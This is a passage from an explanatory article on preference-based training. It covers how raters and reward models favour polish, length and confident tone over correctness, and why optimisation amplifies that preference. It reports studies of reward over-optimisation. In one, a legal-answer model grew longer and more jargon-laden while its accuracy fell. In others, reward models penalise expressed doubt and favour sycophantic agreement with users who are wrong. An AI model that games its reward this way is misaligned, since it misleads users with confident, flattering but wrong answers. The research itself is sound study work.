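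The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, twice the rate for scoring a pair overall. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error. The people checking Gemini's answers needed almost that long for one sentence.

First impressions may have mattered too. As an attention test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though the mismatch had no bearing on whether its statements were true. Layout may have a similar effect. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), which studied answers based on retrieved documents, raters gave bullet-point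 answers higher marks for logical coherence and coverage, whether a person or a model had written them. Bullet points may also help a writer cover more of the topic, so the higher marks could be partly deserved.

### How many errors do raters catch?

The models in the 2023 study, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, are obsolete, and newer ones make different mistakes. More recent experiments suggest that raters still miss many errors, though perhaps fewer than the study's crowdworkers did.

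In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each question, then planted errors in one. Human raters called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest. If raters who missed the errors were equally likely to favour either answer, these figures imply that they noticed the errors in about 44% of pairs. The crowdworkers in the 2023 study caught roughly a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers, even if everything they reported was a real error.

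Annotators can miss many errors that a second check finds. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had judged consistent with their sources. With a language model suggesting possible errors, the researchers found inconsistencies in 128.

Raters also improve with practice. Those working for Jain and colleagues judged 75.1% of sentences correctly in the first round and 82.7% in a later one. They may have improved partly by slowing down, since they spent an average of about 4.6 minutes per sentence across the later round's experiments.

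### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A rater compares a correct answer with a wrong one. With probability 0.2, the rater notices the error and picks the correct answer. Otherwise, the rater picks the more polished answer 75% of the time, or chooses at random if the two are equally polished. The correct answer's chances of winning are then:

equally polished: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60

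wrong answer more polished: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40

If a rater notices the error 20% of the time, and otherwise picks the less polished answer 25% of the time, the correct answer wins 60% of the time against an equally polished wrong answer but only 40% against a more polished one. The rater would have to notice the error one time in three for the correct answer to win half the time against the more polished one (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.5). At the 44% estimated from the planted errors, the correct answer would win 58% of the time. If the wrong answer's confident tone halved the chance of noticing the error, from 20% to 10%, the correct answer would win only 32.5% of the time.

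A weak preference also takes more data to detect. With n independent comparisons, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 0.5/√n. A 60% win rate is 10 percentage points above chance, so it takes about 100 comparisons for that difference to equal two standard errors. The 75% preference for polish, measured between two answers with no noticed error, takes about 16. Even with these sample sizes, roughly half of experiments would fall below the two-standard-error threshold by chance.

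Preference datasets often contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so a preference for the correct answer can still be detectable when raters choose it only 60% of the time. But if the wrong answer is more polished and raters choose the correct one only 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. Combining several raters' votes has the same limitation. Taking the majority verdict raised the first-round accuracy of Jain and colleagues' raters from 75.1% to 80.6%. In the example, though, a majority of three independent raters would choose the correct answer 65% of the time when polish is equal, but only 35% when the wrong answer is more polished.

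The Bradley–Terry formula turns these win rates into score differences by taking the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A 60% win rate gives correctness a lead of 0.41, and a 75% win rate gives polish a lead of 1.10. A reward model that added or subtracted these leads would predict the rater's choices closely but not exactly.

| The correct answer is | It wins, in the example | It wins, adding the score leads |
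|---|---|---|
| more polished | 80% | 82% |
| equally polished | 60% | 60% |
| less polished | 40% | 33% |

The mismatch arises because this rater chooses the correct answer after noticing an error but otherwise goes largely by polish. A Bradley–Terry fit uses fixed scores, so it can only approximate that mixture. The top row also shows why a high win rate for correct answers is poor evidence that raters checked them. If correct answers are usually also better written, they can win 80% of their comparisons even when raters miss four out of five errors.

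### When raters can find the errors

The gap between polish and correctness should shrink when errors are easy to see, or when raters can quickly check for them by running code, searching or counting. Some image ratings fit this prediction. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), which tested pictures for cultural accuracy, overall scores correlated at 0.68 with how well the picture matched its prompt and at 0.45 with image quality. But raters also scored the match itself, which may have made them think about it more. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores for text followed errors more closely when raters had just checked for them. The *CulturalFrames* raters also scored pictures one at a time, and the paper notes that quality often dominates when people choose between two.

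Splitting a check into smaller judgements can also help. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked annotators whether all the lettering in a picture was correct, agreement was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the annotators marked each word separately, it was 0.89. People can agree and still be wrong, but here they only had to judge whether each word matched the request.

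Running a program makes some errors obvious, as it did for voters who could click through the finished web pages. Findeis and colleagues measured the effect on AI judges, using 310 correct solutions to programming-contest problems, each paired with a failing program by GPT-4. Judges that only read the code preferred the correct program 26–42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With a tool that ran the code, they preferred the correct program about 71–72% of the time. The low scores may partly reflect a bias toward GPT-4's style, since the judges were mostly GPT-4 models.

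How developers ask for a preference can also change it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare routes in a driving game. Showing them hidden scores, or training them to judge by a particular standard, brought their choices close to that standard. Rewording the question had a less consistent effect, and the training did not always carry over to a new task. Chatbot developers have no hidden score for truth to show raters, but they can train raters to check facts before choosing.

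AI assistance can help make up for raters' lack of time and knowledge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from better preference labels, reports that labels had an agreement rate of 81% when people worked alone and 87% when they worked with language models. The improvement was greatest on objective questions, such as those about facts or mathematics.

How much an AI assistant helps raters depends heavily on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on the 280 sentences where their AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, without making raters less accurate when the fact-checker's verdict was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but raters made significantly more mistakes by following it when it was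 wrong. Once raters had practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same problem across 3,957 questions on subjects such as facts, deception and unsafe actions. When groups of three raters saw candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, with a short reason for each, their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. On the questions Sonnet had got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison is observational, so the help may not account for the whole fall. Sonnet also had web search when working alone, but not when assisting raters on two sets of factual questions. Still, if developers trained a model on ratings like these, the raters would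 seldom correct mistakes the model shared with their assistant.

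## What do reward models learn from the comparisons?

Suppose raters chose the correct answer in all 100 pairs of a dataset, and in 80 of those pairs the correct answer was also the longer one. A reward model trained on the pairs is given both answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. The model could predict 80 of the choices from length alone and would be penalized only on the other 20. Length is also much easier for a network to measure than correctness, so training may produce a model that mostly rewards length even though no rater cared about it.

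Researchers call this shortcut learning. *DynaCF* (2026) defines it as reliance on cues that predict well in the training data but don't match the intended task. In reward models, the usual cues are length, formatting, stock phrases and confident wording.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a cue such as length gains weight in a reward model. If winners are longer on average, length predicts the winner directly. Length may also correlate with something raters did care about, such as thoroughness, and get part of the credit for it. Both effects come from the kind of pairs in the dataset, so collecting more of the same kind doesn't remove them. The paper's proof assumes a model that adds up fixed features, which real networks resemble only loosely.

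### Can image reward models count?

Su and colleagues tested whether image reward models can recognise what a picture shows. They paired each picture with a right and a wrong description, such as "four cats" and "five cats". A model passed if it scored the right description higher, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The first column below shows how often each model predicted human choices between two pictures, and the others show results on the visual tests.

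| Model | Human choices | Visual tests, average | Same things, rearranged (Winoground) | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CV-Count) | Counting to ten (CountBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 82.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 73.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 79.9 |
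| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 85.9 |

The four older models in the top rows scored close to chance on three of these tests. They did better on CountBench and at spotting an added object, so they could detect some content. Preference training probably didn't cause their weaknesses, because CLIP, the model PickScore and HPSv2 are built on, did about as badly without it.

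HPSv3, by contrast, started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that can answer questions about pictures. Preference training raised its accuracy at predicting human choices from 56.6% to 66.8% but cut its average on the visual tests from 89.4% to 76.5%. Counting got worse on one test and slightly better on the other.

Part of that drop may come from the design of the test. Training uses only the score differences between pictures for the same prompt, so nothing makes scores for different prompts comparable, yet the test compares scores across prompts. The original Qwen model didn't have this problem, because Su and colleagues used the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether the picture was a good image of the description as its score.

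*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing two pictures for one prompt. The same generator made both pictures, but it made one of them from an altered prompt, for example with an object moved from left to right. On 365 such pairs, ImageReward chose the right picture 47.9% of the time, PickScore 50.9% and HPSv2.1 46.3%, so these older models do have trouble with positions. HPSv3 scored 65.2%, slightly better than the 60.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so this test shows no sign that preference training damaged HPSv3.

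### Why gentler training didn't help

Su and colleagues found the same decline when they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on the ImageReward comparisons. Its average score on the visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. They tried three ways to prevent the decline.

The first was to change less of the network, either by training only its last four layers or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Both methods preserved slightly more visual skill but made the model worse at predicting preferences. The loss of visual skill was already larger at early checkpoints than at later ones, so training for too long wasn't the cause. A smaller update still follows the same training signal, which does little to preserve skills that rarely decide a comparison.

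They also averaged the weights of the original and trained models:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × original + λ × trained

This often works because two networks with a common starting point tend to have good networks between them. But that property applies to the task used for training. On predicting preferences, the mixtures scored above a straight line between the two endpoints' scores, though none beat the fully trained model. On the visual tests they scored below the corresponding line, especially when λ was small. The final scoring layer always came from the trained model, so it may have worked badly with features closer to the original's.

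The third method kept the original "Yes" probability as the score and trained it directly. It preserved most of the visual skill but predicted preferences about 2 percentage points less accurately. This fits the idea that replacing the output layer causes some of the loss in visual skill.

### Pairs that share a picture

The remedy that worked was a change to the data. Su and colleagues split a reward into two parts:

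r(image, prompt) = a(image) + m(image, prompt)

Here a is the image's average score over all prompts, which captures its general appeal, and m is the remainder, which depends on how well the image fits this prompt. In an ordinary preference pair, the difference between the scores is:

[a(winner) − a(loser)] + [m(winner, prompt) − m(loser, prompt)]

Training can widen this difference through either bracket, and general appeal is often the easier one. If the pair instead consists of one image with a right and a wrong prompt, a is the same on both sides and cancels:

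m(image, right prompt) − m(image, wrong prompt)

Each of these pairs, which the researchers call CrossPairs, has only one picture, so a prettier picture can't help. The researchers made about 37,000 pairs from existing datasets of visual questions by changing a count by one, swapping two objects' colours or turning "left" into "right". They then mixed these with about 120,000 ordinary comparisons, so the method needed no new votes.

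| Training of Qwen3-2B | Human choices | Visual tests, average | Counting (CV-Count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.3 | 85.4 | 60.4 |
| preferences only | 66.3 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| preferences and ordinary visual questions | 65.2 | 82.2 | 67.7 |
| preferences and CrossPairs | 66.3 | 85.3 | 71.7 |

CrossPairs restored nearly all the lost visual skill without making the model worse at predicting human choices. The third row shows that more than half of the recovery came from including the visual questions, and the rest came from the paired format. However, the score on one test of spatial relations fell from 78.9% to 74.5% when CrossPairs were added.

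Sharing the picture removes one shortcut, but a network might instead learn which captions sound unlikely and ignore the picture. CrossPairs also make scores for different prompts comparable, which would raise the results on these tests even if the model's vision hadn't improved. At least some of the improvement is real, though, because accuracy also rose on MJ-Bench, where people had judged which of two generated pictures fitted a single prompt. It went from 62.4% to 68.0% overall and from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting.

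The better reward model also selected more faithful pictures. In best-of-n selection, its GenEval scores were on average 4.0% higher than those of other reward models. Its lead over HPSv3, the strongest of the others, was smaller. With 50 candidates per prompt from the generator SD-Turbo, it scored 64.5% and HPSv3 scored 62.4%.

When the researchers used the rewards to train generators, the average lead was 5.5%. SD3.5-Medium reached 61.5% on GenEval after 50 rounds of training with the CrossPairs model. With the otherwise identical model trained only on preferences, its score fell from about 46% at round 10 to about 39% at round 50. Both trained generators scored 6.42 on the aesthetic predictor, so the gain in faithfulness came with no visible loss of beauty. But the researchers ran the generator with settings that made its initial pictures poor. The untrained generator scores about 63%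 under ordinary settings, so the experiment shows which reward is better but not whether CrossPairs can improve this generator at its best.

### When the wrong answer has the better style

In *RM-Bench*, a similar test for text reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to produce a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, then rewrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

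One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model gave the correct one-sentence answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

| Model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
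|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The first model had the highest overall average of the nearly 40 tested. It chose the right answer about three times in four when the styles matched, so it had learned something about correctness. But when the wrong answer was more elaborate, it chose the right one only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in code. SOLAR did better when the right answer was plainer, so not every model favours elaborate answers.

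The short versions are summaries, so they may leave out steps of a correct solution that a reader would want. Those omissions could justify a lower score for the summary, but not a higher score for a wrong answer.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) still uses the *RM-Bench* comparisons in its work on removing style biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds 1,000 pairs from real Arena votes in which people chose the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length or formatting will fail even to predict the human votes on these pairs.

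### How little data a format bias needs

Zhang and colleagues measured format bias by removing one feature, such as bold text, from an answer and changing nothing else. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time. One open reward model chose bold text in 95.5% of pairs but emojis in only 15%, so the biases differ widely between models.

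They then created such a bias on purpose. They removed every example that contained lists or bold text, which left 71,600 comparisons, and added pairs in which the version with a list always won. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose lists 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs (0.14%) raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%.

The 100 biased pairs had such a large effect partly because nothing else in the data involved lists. They would probably matter less in an ordinary dataset, where lists appear in both winning and losing answers. Still, the experiment shows how quickly a network can learn a simple cue that always predicts the preferred answer.

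### Flattery, fluff and fog

A reward model that gives lists higher scores may just be reproducing its raters' taste. Testing this requires human votes on pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, cancels most of the accidental changes that rewriting introduces. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

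Four reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. They differed more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time for lists, because people liked lists too. Some disagreement was unavoidable because a majority of three is a noisy measure of what people prefer, but noise can't explain why the errors are skewed in one direction. Across the five features, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the models' choices.

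The training data contained milder versions of some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, answers with a list beat answers without one 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany real expertise, which could explain why it won slightly more often there but people disliked it when it was the only difference. The reward models favored jargon in both cases, so they added their own errors to those of their raters.

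To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. The new version still counted as the loser, so further training taught the models that adding the feature doesn't make a worse answer better. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon, and their scores on a general benchmark barely changed.

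But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. In the added pairs, the feature always appeared in the losing answer, which can train a model to penalize the feature itself. For lists, this moved the model away from people's preferences.

### Removing a cue doesn't add knowledge

Newer reward models show the same kind of overcorrection. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. For school mathematics problems, it compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a wordier correct one of about 480 words. The oldest model chose correct answers much more often when they were long. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose short wrong answers over long correct ones.

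All five reward models penalised expressions of doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt. Training a chatbot on such scores would reward it for sounding certain whether or not it was right.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and subtracted the average for direct ones, which gave a direction corresponding to hedging. Removing the activity along that direction before the model computed its score reduced the penalty for hedging. The same method also reduced length bias and, in most of the models, a preference for answers in a particular position.

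Correcting for length did little to improve correctness, though. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Even without length as a misleading cue, a reward model still has to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. The researchers took questions that each model had judged correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement also made the models agree less when the user was right. A correction can't separate the two cases unless it takes into account whether the user is right.

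### Are they at least good judges of taste?

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Correctness* that reward models don't do well when only taste is at stake, which might seem surprising if they learn polish more readily than correctness. The researchers' WritingPreferenceBench contains 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. To build it, they removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length, then kept pairs that trained annotators had scored differently for creativity, style and emotional effect.

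Four standard reward models chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. General language models used as judges did so 53.9% of the time. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors, which seems to contradict the *RM-Bench* results.

The two findings are compatible if reward models rely on a few simple cues. Length, formatting and a confident tone are easy to measure, and visible errors may be too. Originality, emotional force and subtle mistakes of fact or logic are harder to measure. Polish, in this sense, is the part of human taste that a network can learn easily. A reward model can therefore push a chatbot towards longer, tidier answers without being able to tell a moving story from a dull one.

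The benchmark is an imperfect test of this, partly because one of the four models was built to judge mathematics. That model's English results are also identical to another model's in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Excluding both models' English results raises the average only to about 55%, so the main finding still holds.

It is less certain that reward models are more accurate when they write out their reasoning before choosing. Ying and colleagues highlight an accuracy of 81.8% for such models, but that is one model's score on the English texts. Two others of the same type scored between 50% and 63%.

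### Does more data help?

HPSv3 was trained on more than a million comparisons but still did worse on the visual tests than the model it started from. It scored 76.5%, slightly below the 78.4% of Su and colleagues' preference-only model, which was trained on about a tenth as many comparisons. This gives no sign that more comparisons restore visual skill, though it doesn't show that the extra data did harm, because the two had different starting models. The reward model that Ban, Hsu and colleagues fitted to about 5 million Arena votes also didn't prevent a fall in faithfulness.

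The kind of pair seems to matter more. Tang and colleagues trained a reward model on 80,000 pairs in which one picture got the objects' positions right and the other got some wrong. On their test, it chose the right picture 95.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for HPSv3. The test pairs came from the same procedure and generators as the training pairs, so this figure overstates how well the model would do on other pairs. But when they used the model to train FLUX.1-dev, the generator's score for spatial relations rose from 0.871 to 0.932 on DPG-Bench, a benchmark built by others.

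For text, *Skywork-Reward-V2* combined a large number of comparisons with better checking. Its developers selected 26 million pairs from 40 million. Human annotators had to use a search engine for factual questions and have code run before judging it. The best 8-billion-parameter version based on Qwen3 averaged 82.6% on *RM-Bench*, compared with 70.1% for the leading model in 2024. Based on their own experiments, the developers attribute the improvement to the quality of the data as well as its size.

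Yet three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested came from this project, and all three gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt and sometimes favoured answers that agreed with mistaken users. Careful labelling makes the correct answer win more often, but that answer can still differ from the losing one in ways other than correctness.

Moya and colleagues suggest adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair with the same content in different styles, in which each version counts as the winner half the time. The model minimizes its loss on a tie by giving both versions the same score. A tie has no effect if the scores are already equal, so the researchers choose ties whose two scores differ most. In their experiments, a small set chosen this way reduced the model's reliance on style about as much as a larger random set.

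## Why does optimisation move polish first?

Even when a reward model gives some credit for correctness and never confuses it with polish, training a policy on that reward can make its outputs far more polished but only slightly more correct. A quality improves faster when it has more weight in the reward and when the policy's own outputs vary more in it. Polish usually has more weight than correctness and varies more.

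### The rate at which a feature changes

As described earlier, the ideal policy under a KL penalty reweights each output of the starting model by e^(reward/β). Now take any feature of an output, such as its length or whether it is correct, and write t for 1/β. At t = 0 the policy is the starting model, and a larger t means stronger optimisation. If E₀ is an average over the starting model's outputs, the feature's average in the new policy is:

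E₀[feature × e^(t × reward)] / E₀[e^(t × reward)]

Differentiating this with respect to t gives the rate of change:

E[feature × reward] − E[feature] × E[reward]

These averages are over the outputs of the policy at strength t. The expression is the covariance of the feature with the reward, which is positive when outputs with more of the feature tend to score higher. Shapira and colleagues use the same relation to analyse sycophancy, and show that under weak optimisation the total change is roughly t times the covariance in the starting model.

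If the reward is a weighted sum of independent features, each feature's covariance with the reward is the feature's weight times its variance. Training can't change a feature that never varies, however large its weight. For a yes-or-no feature found in a share p of outputs, the variance is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. Training is therefore slow to reinforce correct answers that the model rarely produces.

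### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Let the reward be 1.10 × polish + 0.41 × correctness. These are the log-odds weights from the earlier example of a rater who misses four out of five errors. Polish follows a standard normal distribution, correctness is 1 or 0, and the two are independent. With β = 0.5, t is 2.

Reweighting the normal distribution of polish raises its average by 2 × 1.10 = 2.2 standard deviations, so the average output is now more polished than about 98.6% of the starting model's outputs. The odds of a correct output grow by a factor of e^(2 × 0.41), or about 2.27.

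| | Before | After | After, if correctness also had a weight of 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average polish | 0 | +2.2 standard deviations | +2.2 standard deviations |
| Success rate on a fairly hard prompt | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Success rate on a very hard prompt | 1% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

The last column shows that better raters would help a good deal, but rare successes would stay rare even if the reward weighted correctness and polish equally.

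The policy could have done much better on the fairly hard prompt. Moving the average polish by 2.2 standard deviations uses 2.2²/2 = 2.42 units of KL divergence, while raising the success rate from 10% to 20% uses only 0.05. Making every output correct would have used ln(10), or about 2.30 units, less than the 2.42 the policy used on polish.

There is some evidence that simple features do move first, even though real rewards are not simple sums and real training only approximates the ideal policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and similar methods. They measured how much of each model's implied reward they could predict from length alone. Length predicted more of it in the smaller models and in models that had stayed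 closer to their starting point. They suggest that a model with little capacity or little room to move relies on simpler features. They did not measure correctness, so the experiment supports only the half of the argument about simple features.

### When polish and correctness are correlated

If correct outputs are, on average, δ standard deviations more polished than wrong ones, the odds of a correct output grow by a factor of e^(t × (0.41 + 1.10 × δ)), because correct outputs also get more reward for polish.

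| Polish of correct outputs relative to wrong ones (δ) | A 10% success rate becomes |
|---|---|
| +0.5 | 43% |
| 0 | 20% |
| −0.37 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 8% |

The same reward can therefore make correctness rise, stay flat or fall, depending on the policy's outputs. In the bottom row, correctness falls even though the reward gives it positive credit.

This could explain why training SD3.5-Medium on PickScore improved its lettering but damaged its composition. Clean letters look better than mangled ones, but a picture with every requested object may look more cluttered than one that leaves some out. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't measure how attractive the correct pictures were.

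A feature that correlates with quality in the preference data may not correlate with it in the policy's outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models the reward as a mixture of true quality and an irrelevant feature that raters happened to favour. If the two are correlated in the comparisons but not in deployment, the reward looks accurate in training, but optimising it can make good outputs less common.

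### A style works everywhere, an answer only once

The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. A change that earns reward on one prompt can therefore spread to the rest, and changes of style spread especially easily. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which looks well organised whatever the question. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, a 2026 paper on reward models for image generators, long training pushed a generator towards an anime style when the prompt had not asked for realism, and sometimes made it add people nobody had requested.

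A correct answer doesn't carry over to other prompts as polish does. Learning to draw five cats for one prompt doesn't help a model work out how many windows another requires, and a valid proof of one theorem is rarely a proof of another. The policy has to find each answer by producing it at least once. In the formula, an output with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

Very rare outputs are in nearly the same position. If 1% of a generator's pictures have the right count, a group of 24 will contain no correct picture 79% of the time, compared with 8% of the time at a 10% success rate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses pass-or-fail rewards, under which a group whose outputs all pass or all fail produces no update. A preference reward still produces an update from 24 wrong pictures, because they differ in lighting and colour. On the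 hardest prompts, training may therefore improve almost nothing except polish.

Some skills do carry over to new prompts, however. Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, trained SD3.5-Medium with an object-counting reward on prompts for two to four objects. Its accuracy on prompts for five or six objects rose from 13% to 48%, so it had partly learned to count in general. They also found that adding more randomness to the sampling sped up learning, up to a point, because the model produced a wider range of pictures.

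### Over-optimisation

In the worked example with independent features, correctness rises slowly but never falls. Quality in real training often improves for a while, then gets worse as the reward keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human votes were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to imitate it. When they optimised a policy against one of these proxies, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted two curves:

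best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes the early improvement and b describes how quickly further optimisation undoes it. In best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

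They also worked out a simple case where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Optimising the proxy then raises both the true reward and the noise in proportion to their variances, so the true reward still rises, but more slowly than the proxy. The worked example behaves similarly, since polish accounts for about 99% of the reward's variance when 10% of outputs are correct. The fall in true reward must have another cause, such as a proxy that is especially inaccurate for the unusual outputs it scores highest.

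These curves don't measure correctness, because the gold score is a preference score. A policy could become more attractive and less accurate without the gold score falling. *Better Call Reward* (2026) measured accuracy in a model trained to answer legal questions. The model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% after 15 training steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong by the end of training, and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. *Better Call Reward* describes the failure as strategic abstention, so the model may have lost some of that accuracy by avoiding questions.

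Splitting the reward into many small questions doesn't remove the problem. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a checklist reward. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, but a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 percentage points from its peak.

An imperfect reward does not always produce this curve, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the true reward makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, so optimising the altered reward does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour outputs that the policy can learn to produce.

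More preference data helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as:

√min(log of the number of comparisons, KL budget)

By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Experiments over that range fitted the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The experiments used a large reward model in place of people, and tested best-of-n selection and direct reweighting of sampled answers instead of training a policy.

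### What early stopping and the KL penalty can do

The same analysis suggests that the KL budget, which is how far a policy can safely move, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Developers can stay within a budget by stopping early or raising β.

Neither method changes what the reward favours. Doubling β to 1 in the worked example halves the gain in polish to 1.1 standard deviations, but the success rate then rises from 10% to only 14%, instead of 20%. Early stopping also requires an independent measure of quality, because the training reward doesn't show when quality has peaked. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO runs with a weak KL constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so the best stopping point can come very early. The legal model's accuracy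 was already falling between the first two checkpoints.

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty does more than early stopping. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this could depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty did more for images. When they trained on composition, their generator reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with or without the penalty, but its DeQA image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, the images converged on one style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical results.

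These findings are compatible. The penalty can preserve qualities the reward doesn't measure, but training takes longer. If the reward mostly measures polish, the penalty may therefore preserve the starting model's correctness, but it doesn't train the policy to be more correct. Collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model also slows over-optimisation, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), but each round helps less than the one before.

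### How group normalisation enlarges small differences

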